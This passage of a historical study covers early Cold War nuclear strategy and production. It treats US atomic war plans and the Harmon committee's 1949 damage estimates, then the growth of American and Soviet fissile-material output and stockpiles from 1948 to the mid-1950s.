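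The bomber crews also had to collect their bombs, because the civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept them in its own storage sites under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Truman refused the military's request for custody in July 1948, a month into the Berlin blockade. According to Hewlett and Duncan, civilian custody was not broken until sometime between autumn 1950 and spring 1951. Weapons and Warfare cites an estimate that the 509th would have needed five to six days to prepare, pick up its bombs and reach a forward base.

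Most of the bombers needed forward bases because they could not fly from the United States to their targets and back. Young recounts in *The American bomb in Britain* (2016) that Britain and the United States had agreed on British bases informally and in great secrecy soon after the war. When the B-29s arrived in 1948, the two governments had still not agreed on terms of use. They reached an agreement in 1950, and Colman's *The 1950 'Ambassador's Agreement' on USAF bases in the UK* describes it as placing no restriction on the airfields. Some American officials still expected that Britain might try to block atomic missions in a crisis. Some on the British side feared that Washington would launch an attack from British airfields regardless of London's views.

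The force was much stronger by April 1950. Strategic Air Command (1950), which ran the long-range bombers, told senior Air Force commanders that it had 512 bombers, half of which could carry atomic bombs. In the first strike, on the sixth day, 201 bombers from Britain would attack 26 target areas, almost eight aircraft for each, and ten B-36s, the new heavy bombers, would attack six more. Most of the aircraft from Britain would carry no atomic bomb and would accompany the others to jam radar and spread out the Soviet defences.

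The same briefing listed many weaknesses. The command had no long-range fighter escorts, and four of its eight British bases had runways of only 6,000 feet, which were inadequate or marginal for the aircraft assigned to them. Only three bases in Britain had essential equipment. The command also had target information for just 60 of Offtackle's 123 targets and would have had to send reconnaissance aircraft to find the other 63. At 2.4 bombs per target, 60 targets would have taken about 145 bombs, fewer than the official count of 170 for 1949. In early 1950 the United States therefore had more bombs than it could assign to targets without further reconnaissance.

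### The Harmon committee's estimate of the damage

James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, doubted that air power alone could win a war. In October 1948 he asked the Joint Chiefs whether the bombers could reach their targets and what the bombs would do to the Soviet war effort. The Air Force took the first question, and a committee of six officers from the three services under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon took the second, reporting on 12 May 1949.

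*Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) assumed that every bomb in Trojan's initial attack would reach its target, with a circular error probable of 3,000 feet, meaning that half the bombs would fall within that distance of the aiming point. The assumed accuracy was optimistic for the time. By the Strategic Air Command's own figures, crews making a first radar run on a target missed by around 5,000 feet in early 1949, and the error fell to about 2,500 feet only over the following year.

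The committee wanted to work out the damage factory by factory but lacked the information for most Soviet cities. It studied seven industries separately and estimated the rest from the share of urban area that the bombs would destroy, on the premise that industry is mostly located where people live. It concluded that the attack would:

- reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, though not permanently
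- kill up to 2.7 million people and injure another 4 million, out of 28 million in the 70 cities
- have at least a 70 percent chance of disabling 76 percent of oil-refining capacity and all refining of high-octane aviation fuel
- do little to electricity generation, of which it would disable about 1 percent

Harmon and colleagues also calculated the damage if only some of the bombs arrived. The bomb numbers below apply their percentages to Trojan's 133 bombs:

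| Share of bombs delivered | Bombs | Urban area with heavy to medium damage | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 33 | 5% | 750,000 |
| 50% | 67 | 10% | 1.5 million |
| 75% | 100 | 15% | 2.25 million |
| 100% | 133 | 20% | 3 million |

The committee rounded these figures, which probably explains why the last row exceeds 2.7 million deaths. Damage rises in proportion to the number of bombs, so the table shows no threshold at which the Soviet economy collapses. The committee warned against scaling its estimates for particular industries in the same way, because the damage depends on which factories the bombs hit.

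The committee did not expect the attack to bring surrender. It thought the bombing would confirm what most Soviet citizens had heard from their government about foreign powers, unite them, and make them more willing to fight. A minority might hope to be freed from the regime, but the committee expected this group to have little influence unless Allied forces quickly exploited the shock. Under Trojan, the Allies would have had few troops in Europe to do so. The committee also pointed to Germany, which had kept up and even increased its output of essential war materials under bombing until 1944. It expected Soviet industry to recover by similar means but less efficiently.

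The bombing would not stop the Soviet army either, mainly because its effects would come too late. The army already had enough tanks, guns, ammunition, vehicles and food for its first campaigns, and its fuel stocks were short but not critical. Destroying refineries and factories would weaken it only as these supplies ran down. American intelligence expected the heaviest Soviet ground fighting in the first 90 days, by which time the army might have taken most of Western Europe. Having many more bombs would not have solved this problem as long as they were dropped on industry.

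Even so, Harmon and colleagues thought the advantages of using the bomb early would be "transcending". They saw no other way to do serious damage quickly and recommended preparing to deliver as many bombs as possible. Their report is evidence that the bombs of 1949 could not win a war alone, but not that they were useless.

They also did not estimate how many bombs would reach their targets. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, was confident that the offensive would work as planned. Admiral Louis Denfeld, the chief of naval operations, objected that Vandenberg's assumptions went beyond the known facts. The Navy was competing with the Air Force for money, which gave Denfeld an interest in objecting, but in March 1949 the Joint Intelligence Committee largely agreed with him. It found that so little was known about Soviet air defences that the Air Force could easily have underestimated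 them.

### Secrecy about the count

On 31 January 1949, three days after the Joint Chiefs approved Trojan, Senator Brien McMahon spoke to the Economic Club of Detroit. McMahon, the main author of the Atomic Energy Act, had just become chairman of the congressional committee that oversaw the Atomic Energy Commission. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* quotes him asking, "Do we possess five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs?" He said he did not know how many bombs the country had or how fast it was making more, but fifty was close if the stockpile was 56 that month. He had not decided whether the government should publish the number, but he thought the question was fundamental to democratic government.

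Secrecy made it hard for Congress to judge what to fund. Legislators who did not know how many bombs there were could not tell whether bombs, aircraft or assembly crews were scarcest.

Nobody had told the Joint Intelligence Committee the timing, scale or likely effectiveness of the atomic attacks, so it left them out of its estimate of how far and how fast Soviet forces would advance. It did note that the bombing could be expected to slow the Soviet campaigns. Harmon's committee then used this estimate as its starting point.

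Secrecy may have helped to deter an attack by hiding how few bombs the United States had. An outsider who assumed that Hanford had kept up its output of late 1945 would have estimated that the country had more than 100 Nagasaki-type bombs by June 1948, twice the official count. The outsider would also have had no reason to suspect that only about 30 aircraft could carry them.

### What the monopoly was worth

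Many historians think the American monopoly provided little usable power. Harry Borowski titled his 1982 history of the early Strategic Air Command *A Hollow Threat*. The figures for mid-1948 support this view. With about 30 suitable aircraft and bombs that each took more than two days to assemble, the force could not have struck quickly. If all 50 bombs had reached their targets, the Harmon table implies about 1.1 million deaths and heavy to medium damage to about 8 percent of Soviet urban area. That death toll is far below the some 27 million people the Soviet Union lost in the war against Germany, which it fought to the end.

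This argument is weaker for 1950. By then the Air Force had about 250 aircraft that could carry atomic bombs and planned to hit 32 targets in its first strike. It still had serious problems, but many of the bombers would probably have got through. The force could destroy much of Moscow and Leningrad in the first week, so it was a real threat even if it could not keep the Soviet army out of Paris.

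Other historians argue that a few dozen bombs were enough to deter the Soviet Union and might have been enough to coerce it. A country can deter an attack without being able to win the war, as long as the attacker expects to lose more than it would gain. The committee estimated that 33 delivered bombs would have killed about 750,000 people. Soviet leaders also had to consider that the United States might have more bombs than it did.

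The Berlin blockade is ambiguous evidence of whether the bomb deterred the Soviet Union. Soviet forces did not shoot down the transport aircraft, which suggests that they were unwilling to risk war. But there is little reason to think that they wanted another war so soon after the last one, with or without American bombs. The American nuclear monopoly may have kept the crisis from escalating, but it did not prevent the blockade or end it quickly, since the blockade lasted until May 1949.

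Coercion is harder than deterrence because the other side has to believe that the threat would be carried out over the issue in dispute. American leaders had not settled among themselves whether they would use the bomb. Admiral William Leahy, Truman's military chief of staff, opposed relying solely on it in Halfmoon because nobody could be sure that the president would authorise its use. Forrestal's diary records Truman saying in September 1948 that he hoped never to make such a decision again but would do so if necessary.

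The official count of American bombs rose from 50 in 1948 to 299 in 1950, but Truman did not use any in the Korean War, which began in June 1950. This favours the view that political and moral restraint held the United States back more than the shortage of bombs did, since if shortage had been the main limit, its leaders should have become readier to use or threaten them as the stockpile grew. The evidence is not conclusive, because military planners also wanted to save the bombs for a war with the Soviet Union. For the defence of Western Europe the limits were physical, because the Air Force of 1948 had too few aircraft and its assembly teams were too slow, which greater resolve could not have changed.

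### The case for preventive war

Some Americans and Britons argued that the West should confront the Soviet Union while the United States still had a monopoly on atomic bombs and the risk was lower. They expected the Soviet Union to build its own bombs eventually, which would make any later war far more destructive. In January 1946 Groves wrote that if the United States were realistic, it would not let any power outside its firm alliances build atomic weapons, and would destroy such a power's capacity to make them. In the following years the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed threatening war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy. In 1950 the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, after he spoke publicly of destroying the Soviet atomic sites.

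Advocates of preventive war were not alone in believing that time favoured the Soviet Union. In April 1950 Kenney (1950), an Air Force general and the first head of the Strategic Air Command, assessed a forecast that the Soviet Union would have 1,200 B-29-type bombers by July 1952. He thought that it could reach that number sooner, and have 1,500 by mid-1952 if it wanted them.

In November 1948 Truman approved a policy paper that ruled out starting a war against the Soviet Union. The stockpile figures also give reason to doubt that such a war was practical. If the official counts are mid-year figures, the United States had enough bombs for Trojan from about March 1949, less than six months before the first Soviet test at the end of August. If they are year-end figures, the monopoly had already ended by the time the stockpile reached 133. An attack in 1948 would have relied on about 50 bombs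 and 30 aircraft, and the Soviet army could have occupied Western Europe in response.

Harmon and colleagues found in May 1949 that the United States did not know enough about the Soviet atomic installations to assign bombs to them. They also saw no evidence that bombs aimed at the 70 cities would destroy a significant part of the Soviet bomb programme by chance. These findings weaken the argument that a preventive war could have succeeded by destroying the programme without defeating the Soviet Union.

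## How the American arsenal grew from dozens to thousands, 1948 to 1955

Between 1948 and 1955 the official count of American nuclear weapons rose from 50 to 2,422. Designers learned to make more bombs from the same fissile material, and the Atomic Energy Commission built reactors and enrichment plants that produced far more of it. Better designs accounted for about half of the growth up to 1950. After that, the stockpile grew roughly in line with the output of highly enriched uranium.

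The comparisons below treat the official stockpile counts as figures for 30 June, based on two sources. *History of the Nuclear Stockpile* (Norris, Cochran and Arkin) dates the 1947 count of 13 bombs to the end of June, and the Department of Energy (2024) dates the stockpile's later peak to the end of fiscal year 1967.

### Composite cores and the Sandstone tests

Highly enriched uranium was more plentiful than plutonium in the late 1940s. By mid-1948 Oak Ridge had produced 3.7 tonnes of uranium enriched to at least 90 percent, while Hanford had separated roughly half a tonne of plutonium. Until composite cores became available, only the wasteful gun-type bomb could use that uranium.

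According to Norris and colleagues, the Commission had untested composite cores in stock by the end of 1947 for the Mark III, the production version of the Nagasaki bomb. In April and May 1948, in Operation Sandstone, it exploded three devices at Enewetak Atoll in the Pacific to test composite cores and another improvement, levitation. Levitation increased the yield by 75 percent for the same quantity of fissile material.

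If Chuck Hansen's estimate of 2 to 2.5 kg of plutonium per composite core is right, the same amount of plutonium could supply 2.5 to 3 times as many cores as before. The Sandstone results let the Commission double its small stockpile. The smaller increase is not surprising, because each bomb also needed an initiator and explosive charges.

Both improvements went into the Mark IV, the first mass-produced atomic bomb, which the Commission made from March 1949 to April 1951. Production began about ten months after the last Sandstone test, much less time than the Commission needed to build a reactor. But most of the 123 bombs built in the year ending June 1949 may have been Mark IIIs, since the Mark IV was in production for only the last four months of that year. Much of the early growth therefore probably came from composite cores in the older bomb and a better supply of parts.

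The Commission also replaced bombs it had only recently built. According to the Department of Energy, it built 1,192 bombs and retired 521 from 1950 to 1952. The department counts converted and modified weapons as retired, along with those dismantled for good, so many of the 521 probably returned to the stockpile in a newer form. Fissile material from the retired bombs could go into their replacements, so the number of bombs built in a year is a poor guide to how much new material they needed.

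### The expansion programmes

The Commission first expanded production in July 1947, when it authorised General Electric to build two more reactors at Hanford. This date comes from History Associates' *History of the Production Complex* (1987), a study of plant site selection for the Department of Energy. After an Army study raised doubts about whether the Pacific Northwest could withstand Soviet bombers, the Commission considered building a second Hanford elsewhere. Its staff first estimated the cost at $270 million, then raised the estimate to $430 million in July 1948.

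The staff advised against the plan. They argued that if an attack disabled Hanford, Los Alamos had enough plutonium in stock to keep making weapons for a time, and Oak Ridge could make up the loss with more U-235. The only material they could not stockpile was polonium for initiators, and research reactors could produce enough of that. Their argument implied that the country was not running out of plutonium. The Commission dropped the plan on 5 August 1948.

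Military demand soon exceeded this reserve. In March 1949 the Commission approved K-29, a third diffusion building at Oak Ridge. In May the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that the armed forces needed far more bombs than the Commission's plants could supply. After the first Soviet test that August, Truman announced a programme to develop thermonuclear weapons, which release much of their energy through fusion. In February 1950 officials began planning two reactors to make tritium for these weapons.

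The new reactors would use heavy water instead of graphite to slow neutrons, and operators could switch them from making tritium to making plutonium. Planners wanted a new site because construction at Hanford might have disrupted plutonium production there. The Commission eventually built five of the reactors at Savannah River.

The Korean War, which began in June 1950, led the United States to build two more diffusion buildings at Oak Ridge, K-31 and K-33, and a new diffusion plant at Paducah, Kentucky. The 1952 programme added a third diffusion site, near Portsmouth, Ohio, and doubled the number of process buildings at Paducah.

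| Plant | Approval, site choice or start of work | Start-up | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| H and DR reactors, Hanford | July 1947 | October 1949 and October 1950 | 27 and 39 months |
| Five reactors, Savannah River | February 1950 | December 1953 to March 1955 | 46 to 61 months |
| Paducah diffusion plant | November 1950 | 1952 | about 2 years |
| Portsmouth diffusion plant | 1952 | September 1954 to February 1956 | 2 to 4 years |

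The starting points are not strictly comparable, because Savannah River's is the start of planning, before a site was chosen, and Paducah's is the Commission's acquisition of the land. Paducah's start-up date is also uncertain. The Department of Energy's *Highly Enriched Uranium* (2005) gives 1952 in its account of the plant and 1953 in its chronology. The earlier date fits better, since new units at Paducah were raising output at Oak Ridge from November 1952.

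Hanford also gained three larger reactors. C Reactor, designed for 650 megawatts, started up in November 1952, and KW and KE, designed for 1,800 megawatts each, followed in January and April 1955. The builders kept fairly close to schedule. In mid-1953 the Commission expected the first Savannah River reactor to start in September and KW to be ready in October 1954, and each was about three months late.

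Making plutonium at Hanford required at least seven months of irradiation and cooling, so H Reactor could hardly have added to the supply before May 1950. If these steps took as long at Savannah River, the reactors planned there from February 1950 produced their first plutonium in mid-1954 at the earliest. The expansion that followed the Soviet test therefore explains none of the stockpile's growth in 1950 and very little in 1951.

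### Yearly output and the stockpile

The HEU figures below come from the Department of Energy and include only uranium enriched to 90 percent or more. Oak Ridge also made large amounts of less enriched HEU, but operators fed much of it back into the enrichment plants, so including it would count some uranium twice. The plutonium figures are estimates of what the reactors in service on 30 June could make in a full year at design power, based on von Hippel's figure of 0.9 grams per megawatt-day.

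| Year to 30 June | HEU produced (tonnes) | Plutonium capacity (kg a year, estimated) | Weapons built | Stockpile | HEU produced to date, per weapon in the stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 1.4 | 250 | 43 | 50 | 75 kg |
| 1949 | 1.6 | 250 | 123 | 170 | 31 kg |
| 1950 | 1.7 | 380 | 264 | 299 | 23 kg |
| 1951 | 1.1 | 460 | 284 | 438 | 18 kg |
| 1952 | 4.2 | 460 | 644 | 841 | 15 kg |
| 1953 | 7.3 | 670 | 345 | 1,169 | 17 kg |
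| 1954 | 14.3 | 1,000 | 535 | 1,703 | 20 kg |
| 1955 | 17.4 | 2,700 | 806 | 2,422 | 21 kg |

Estimating plutonium from reactor power is reasonable, since Westinghouse Hanford's *Plutonium and tritium produced in the Hanford Site production reactors* found that the site's plutonium records agreed with calculations based on the heat the reactors released. But design power is only a rough guide to output in any single year. The 1948 figure is probably too high because B Reactor had gone on standby in 1946. Later Hanford figures may be too low because engineers raised the reactors' power during the 1950s. The 1955 figure assumes 500 megawatts for each Savannah River reactor, slightly more than its design power, and makes no allowance for the neutrons used to make tritium.

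The Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (2012) reports that the amounts of plutonium the country produced and discarded before 1970 are uncertain, because measurement was poorer then. It also reports that wartime use and all tests consumed only 3.4 of the 103.4 tonnes that American production reactors ever made. Testing therefore took a noticeable share of the material only in the first few years.

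HEU output fell by a third in the year to June 1951, just as the Korean War increased the demand for bombs. One possible cause is that K-29 was still filling with uranium gas. Output then almost quadrupled in a year, and from late 1952 each new unit at Paducah raised it further. Paducah enriched uranium to no more than 2 percent and sent it to Oak Ridge, and later to Portsmouth, to be enriched to HEU.

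### How much of the growth came from each source

The American arsenal grew from 50 bombs in mid-1948 to 299 in mid-1950. This is the best period for separating the effect of better bomb designs from that of greater fissile material output, because the new cores were entering production while most of the new plants were still unbuilt. Separating the two effects requires an estimate of the plutonium available at both dates.

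Hanford shipped about 9 kg of plutonium a month in early 1947. *Four years at Hanford*, an account of the site from 1946 to 1950, puts the production rate at the end of 1950 at 299 percent of the 1946 rate. That means about 42 kg a month if the 1946 rate is the year's average in Wellerstein's figures, or 30 kg if it is the lower rate of that autumn. At their design power, the five reactors then in service would have made 38 kg a month.

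If output rose steadily from 9 to 38 kg a month, Hanford had separated about 500 kg by mid-1948 and 1,140 kg by mid-1950. Subtracting roughly 30 kg for the two wartime explosions, Crossroads and Sandstone leaves about 470 kg and 1,110 kg. At 6.2 kg per bomb, that is enough for 76 and 178 bombs of the Nagasaki type. The 249 bombs added over the two years then divide as follows:

- 26 bombs could have come from plutonium that was already on hand but unused in mid-1948 (76 − 50)
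- 102 could have come from new plutonium, even with the old core (178 − 76)
- 121 were more than the old core could have supplied (299 − 178)

New designs therefore account for about half of the growth. This estimate is rough, but it does not depend heavily on Hanford's exact output. If the final rate was 30 kg a month, the last figure rises to about 140 bombs, and at 42 kg it falls to about 110. Any plutonium still in process would increase the share that depended on the new designs.

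Much of the fissile material in the bombs beyond the old core's limit could be uranium. Oak Ridge had produced 7 tonnes of weapons-grade HEU by mid-1950, so the Commission had plenty to combine with its plutonium. At 2 to 2.5 kg of plutonium per composite core, the mid-1950 supply would have been enough for more than 400 bombs. The official count of 299 suggests that the Commission had not yet converted all its plutonium to the new cores, or that other parts and the pace of production still limited the stockpile.

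From 1950 to 1955, by contrast, the larger supply of HEU supported most of the growth, although designers could still use plutonium more efficiently. The stockpile grew 8.1-fold, and the total amount of weapons-grade HEU the country had produced grew 7.3-fold, from 7 to 51 tonnes. By the estimates above, total plutonium output grew only four- to fivefold, so the average weapon probably contained less plutonium in 1955 than in 1950.

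The United States also used fissile material to make weapons more powerful. The total yield of the stockpile rose from 1.25 megatons in 1948 to 2,880 in 1955, and the average yield per weapon rose from 25 kilotons to about 1.2 megatons. Norris and colleagues date the first thermonuclear weapon in the stockpile to early 1954, and high-yield fission bombs had arrived in July 1953. Between mid-1952 and mid-1955, the United States produced 22 to 27 kg of weapons-grade HEU for each weapon it added, compared with 8 to 13 kg in the four years before. Some of this uranium went into tests, reactors and reserves, but bigger bombs are a likely reason for much of the increase.

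Smaller weapons also created new demand. The Mark 5, the first lightweight bomb, weighed about 3,000 pounds and entered the stockpile in May 1952. A Navy depth bomb, warheads for the Army's Corporal and Honest John missiles, and an atomic artillery shell followed soon after. Until then the Air Force had been almost the only service able to use the bomb. The Army and Navy now wanted weapons of their own.

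### Reactor damage, ore and electricity

Damage to the graphite had halved Hanford's output in 1946, but by 1950 engineers had largely solved the problem. *Four years at Hanford* credits annealing, a heat treatment that reverses some of the damage, as well as uranium slugs that held up better under irradiation, higher operating power and improved separation. The site produced three times as much plutonium as in 1946 with five reactors instead of three, or 1.8 times as much per reactor. Without these improvements, the Commission would have had to build another $225 million of facilities to produce the same amount, nearly as much as the first estimate for a second Hanford.

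The three wartime reactors, which engineers had feared might soon fail, ran until 1965, 1967 and 1968. By the early 1960s each ran at more than 2,000 megawatts, at least eight times its design power, according to the Department of Energy. The first eight Hanford reactors had a combined design power of 5,650 megawatts and eventually ran at about 21,000. Upgrades added nearly three times the original capacity. A state with working reactors can sometimes increase its output greatly without building more, although the full gain at Hanford took more than a decade.

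Uranium became the tighter limit as the plants multiplied. Von Hippel estimates that making one tonne of plutonium required irradiating about 1,600 tonnes of uranium. In mid-1953 stocks of uranium for the plants were lower than they had been in recent years. The reactors at Hanford and Savannah River needed all the natural uranium the Commission had, so the diffusion plants had to run entirely on uranium that had already been through a reactor.

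This uranium could be used as a substitute because irradiation lowered its U-235 content only from 0.72 to about 0.64 percent. In 1947 Hanford had still been sending it to waste tanks. Recovering it in large quantities allowed the Commission to keep its growing number of diffusion plants running, which justified the earlier decision to give recovery priority over new reactors. Uranium purchases also rose. The government bought about 250,000 tonnes of natural uranium between 1944 and 1971, an average of almost 9,000 a year, whereas in 1947 the Commission had expected only about 3,000 tons of oxide in the coming year.

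Electricity made up 85 to 90 percent of the operating cost of a diffusion plant, according to History Associates, so the Commission looked for sites with cheap and plentiful power. It also wanted the sites as far as possible from Soviet bombers, and by 1950 its staff were considering only the South and the Ohio River region. To save time after the Korean War began, the staff limited the search for the first new diffusion site to land the government already owned.

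Repeated strikes and a severe housing shortage then delayed construction at Paducah. When the Commission looked for its next site, it met fierce opposition in Louisville, and craft unions in Cincinnati refused its contract terms, so it settled on Portsmouth, its third choice. These problems caused delays, but the government still built the plants it had decided on.

### When fissile material stopped being the limit

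By mid-1952 the Commission's expansion had exceeded the Defense Department's requirements, and officials began to cut back some of the facilities that made bomb parts. They cancelled a third plant for high-explosive components, planned for Spoon River, Illinois. In 1953 they decided to put the new plutonium fabrication plant at Savannah River, one of three, on standby. The country had lacked castings and initiators for its plutonium in 1947, but it now had more capacity to make parts than it needed. The largest reactors and the Portsmouth diffusion plant were still under construction, so fissile material was probably the main limit on the stockpile in these years.

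The HEU figures are consistent with this. The stockpile grew from 299 weapons in 1950 to 22,229 in 1961, but in every one of those years the country had produced between 15 and 26 kg of weapons-grade HEU for each weapon in the stockpile. The ratio had fallen steeply from 75 kg in 1948, as the Commission began to use its idle uranium and gained a better supply of parts. The steady ratio after 1950 does not prove that material limited the number of weapons, because planners built plants to supply the number they wanted. If the military had asked for fewer weapons, the Commission would presumably have built fewer plants.

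From 1955 the Commission consistently exceeded its production goals for fissile material. Oak Ridge and Portsmouth made about 70 percent of all American HEU between 1956 and 1964. Output of weapons-grade HEU peaked at 79 tonnes in the year to June 1961, more than the country had produced in total by mid-1955.

The armed forces found uses for the extra material. Norris and colleagues count about 7,000 warheads for air-defence missiles, built in response to inflated estimates of the Soviet bomber force, which had about 160 aircraft. Planners would hardly have made so many if they had needed to ration fissile material, so scarcity had probably eased by the end of the 1950s. The exact year is hard to identify because demand kept growing with supply.

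The shortage of fissile material was clearly over by 1964. President Johnson announced cuts in enriched uranium and plutonium production, including the closure of one reactor at Savannah River and three at Hanford. Oak Ridge shut down K-25 and K-27, its two oldest diffusion buildings. The United States stopped making highly enriched uranium (HEU) for weapons that year because, according to the Department of Energy, it had met its defence needs. Portsmouth continued to make HEU for reactors, mainly those in naval ships.

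Plutonium production declined more slowly. It peaked at 2.1 tonnes a year at Savannah River in 1964 and 5.3 tonnes at Hanford in 1965, and the last production reactors did not shut down until the late 1980s. The stockpile kept growing for three years after HEU production for weapons ended, reaching its maximum of 31,255 warheads in 1967. Later generations of warheads used HEU from the ones they replaced, as von Hippel notes, so the United States could keep introducing new weapons without enriching more uranium for them.

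## The Soviet Union after its first test in August 1949

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb, RDS-1, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. At the time, it had one production reactor, with a design power of 100 megawatts, and its first enrichment plant had not started up. When the United States carried out the Trinity test, it had three reactors of 250 megawatts each and a large enrichment complex.

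The bomb design was a smaller risk. According to *Слагаемые успеха советского Атомного проекта* ("Components of the Success of the Soviet Atomic Project"; Artemov, 2020), the project's leaders decided to follow the technical parameters of the American bombs, which they knew from espionage. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa objected that the country could not catch up by following others, but Stalin agreed with those who thought an independent path was more likely to fail. RDS-1 was therefore an implosion bomb much like the Nagasaki bomb, and the Soviet Union could build as many copies as its plutonium allowed.

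### The first reactor and the first bomb

The reactor, known as A, stood at the Mayak plutonium complex near Chelyabinsk in the Urals. *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia* (Diakov, 2011) reconstructs its operation from Soviet government papers and memoirs. The core held 120 to 130 tonnes of natural uranium in more than 1,100 vertical channels through a block of graphite. The chain reaction began on 10 June 1948, and the reactor reached full power 12 days later. At that power it made about 100 grams of plutonium a day, enough for one bomb every nine weeks.

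Breakdowns kept the reactor from sustaining that rate. The aluminium liners of the channels corroded, uranium slugs swelled, and cooling water leaked into the graphite. After each leak, the operators stopped the reactor for up to ten hours to dry the graphite with air. By January 1949 leaks were so frequent that the operators shut the reactor down to replace every liner, and it did not run again until 26 March. The historian Kate Brown writes that accidents at the complex began on the first day of operation, and that managers saved money on training and safety while rushing to make the first cores.

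Reactor A produced 16.5 kg of plutonium in 1948 and 19 kg in 1949. If it had made 100 grams every day from the time it reached full power, it would have produced about 56 kg by the end of 1949. The stoppages therefore reduced output by about 20 kg, enough plutonium for three bombs.

By the day of the test the reactor had made about 27 kg of plutonium, assuming it ran at a steady rate from the March restart to the end of the year. Much of that plutonium was still in the fuel slugs. Slugs stayed in the reactor for about 100 days and then cooled in a pool for 30 to 40 more, so the fuel loaded in March could not have reached the separation plant before August. The plutonium in RDS-1 must therefore have come almost entirely from the 1948 output. In the early 1950s the plant lost about 13 percent of the plutonium to waste. At that rate, it could have recovered at most 14 kg from the 1948 fuel.

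On 18 August 1949, Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific head, drafted an order for the test. It gives the mass of plutonium in the device as 6.4 kg, about a quarter of everything the reactor had made and at least 45 percent of what the plant could have separated. Kurchatov put the chance of a weaker explosion than planned at about one in ten. After a failure, replacing the core would have taken at least two months of reactor output.

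The Americans had also used a large share of their plutonium in their first test, but Hanford separated more in October 1945 alone than the Soviet reactor made in all of 1949.

Managers at Mayak also avoided a possible delay by starting the separation plant in December 1948 without waiting for adequate waste storage. According to *Russian/Soviet Nuclear Warhead Production* (Cochran and Norris, 1993), the operators diluted the radioactive waste and released it into the Techa River, the main source of drinking water for many of the 28,100 people living along it. A later study found a significant increase in leukaemia among them.

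### More reactors, 1950 to 1955

The government decided to build three larger reactors on 25 September 1948, 11 months before the test. Each of these AV reactors had a design power of 300 megawatts. The first started up in April 1950, 18 months after the decision, whereas the first of Hanford's post-war reactors had taken 27 months from authorisation. The other two followed in April 1951 and September 1952.

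Kurchatov also found ways to get more plutonium from reactor A. In April 1949 he proposed running it at 170 to 190 megawatts in winter and 140 to 150 in summer, when the cooling water was warmer. That raised output to as much as 140 grams a day. Designers had found that a bomb could tolerate more plutonium-240, so he suggested leaving the uranium slugs in the reactor longer to get more plutonium from each tonne.

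| Year | New plutonium reactors | Plutonium produced | Total to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | A | 16 kg | 16 kg |
| 1949 | none | 19 kg | 35 kg |
| 1950 | AV-1 | 69 kg | 104 kg |
| 1951 | AV-2, OK-180 | 211 kg | 315 kg |
| 1952 | AV-3 | 307 kg | 622 kg |
| 1953 | none | 319 kg | 941 kg |
| 1954 | none | 294 kg | 1,235 kg |
| 1955 | I-1, near Tomsk | 349 kg | 1,584 kg |

These are Diakov's figures for plutonium in reactor fuel, before any losses in separation. The Russian edition of the article prints 207 kg for 1952, but the output of the individual reactors adds up to 307 kg, which also fits the running total. From 1950 on, the figures are mostly estimates from reactor power. For reactor A, Diakov assumes an average of about 180 megawatts until 1954.

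Output rose elevenfold between 1949 and 1951 but hardly changed from 1952 to 1954, although AV-3 had just started up. One reason is that AV-3 made tritium as well as plutonium in its first years. Diakov puts its plutonium output at about 20 kg in 1953, compared with 108 kg each for AV-1 and AV-2. If AV-3 had matched them, the Soviet Union would have had another 88 kg that year, enough for about 14 bombs of the first type. The heavy-water reactor OK-180 made plutonium for only two years before its operators switched it to other materials, including tritium. The Soviet Union was by then developing thermonuclear weapons, and it tested its first on 12 August 1953.

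### The diffusion plant in the Urals

The Soviet Union had much less HEU than plutonium in these years, the reverse of the American position. According to Podvig's *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia* (2011), the first gaseous diffusion plant, D-1 near Sverdlovsk, started up in November 1949, more than two months after the test. It could enrich uranium only to 75 percent and produced about 180 grams a day at that level. A second plant then had to raise the enrichment to 90 percent by electromagnetic separation, which uses magnets to sort the isotopes by weight.

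The plant had run into trouble during construction and start-up. Much of the uranium gas never reached the last stages because it reacted with the metal surfaces inside the machines. Suppliers faced severe penalties. Artemov recounts that after inspectors rejected a valve for one of the plant's vacuum pumps, the managers of the factory that made it went on trial and the head of their ministry department lost his job.

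Podvig estimates the capacity of each plant in separative work units, a measure of the effort that enrichment takes. By his figures for the whole Soviet programme, 1 kg of weapons-grade HEU took about 211 units. Dividing his capacity estimates by that number gives a rough idea of how much HEU the Sverdlovsk plants could make in a year at full capacity:

- D-1 alone, from late 1949: about 47 kg
- with D-3, from 1952 or 1953: about 280 kg
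- with D-4, from 1954: about 760 kg
- with SU-3, from 1955: about 1,230 kg

At 15 to 18 kg of HEU per implosion bomb, D-1 could have supplied about three uranium bombs a year. By 1955 the plants could have supplied about 70 to 80 a year, more than the reactors could have supplied with the old plutonium core. These figures are upper limits for the plants counted, because new plants needed time to fill with gas. They exclude another diffusion plant, which opened near Tomsk in July 1953. American plants still produced far more HEU, 14.3 tonnes in the year to June 1954.

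The Soviet Union first tested a composite core on 18 October 1951, when an aircraft dropped RDS-3 at Semipalatinsk. A plan for the 1953 tests, translated in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Amounts of fissile materials in early Soviet nuclear devices* (2012), included another composite bomb, RDS-4, and smaller plutonium devices. All of them used less plutonium than RDS-1. Soviet designers were therefore reducing the plutonium in each bomb about five years after the Americans started to.

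### The plan for 153 bombs

In October 1949, the Soviet government adopted a plan for the atomic industry for 1950 to 1954. According to Artemov, its aim was to produce as many bombs as possible, which the planners put at 153. They used that number to work out how much ore, uranium metal and fissile material the industry would need, and then how much to invest. They first set investment at 20 billion roubles and raised it to 27 billion a year later. Actual spending was higher than that.

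The plan was made without regard to the state's general five-year plan. Other industries had to meet the atomic programme's needs, whatever the effect on their own work. In September 1948 the programme had already taken over the site of an unfinished car factory in Novosibirsk for a uranium metal plant. The car ministry had spent 60 million roubles on the site and received no warning of the takeover.

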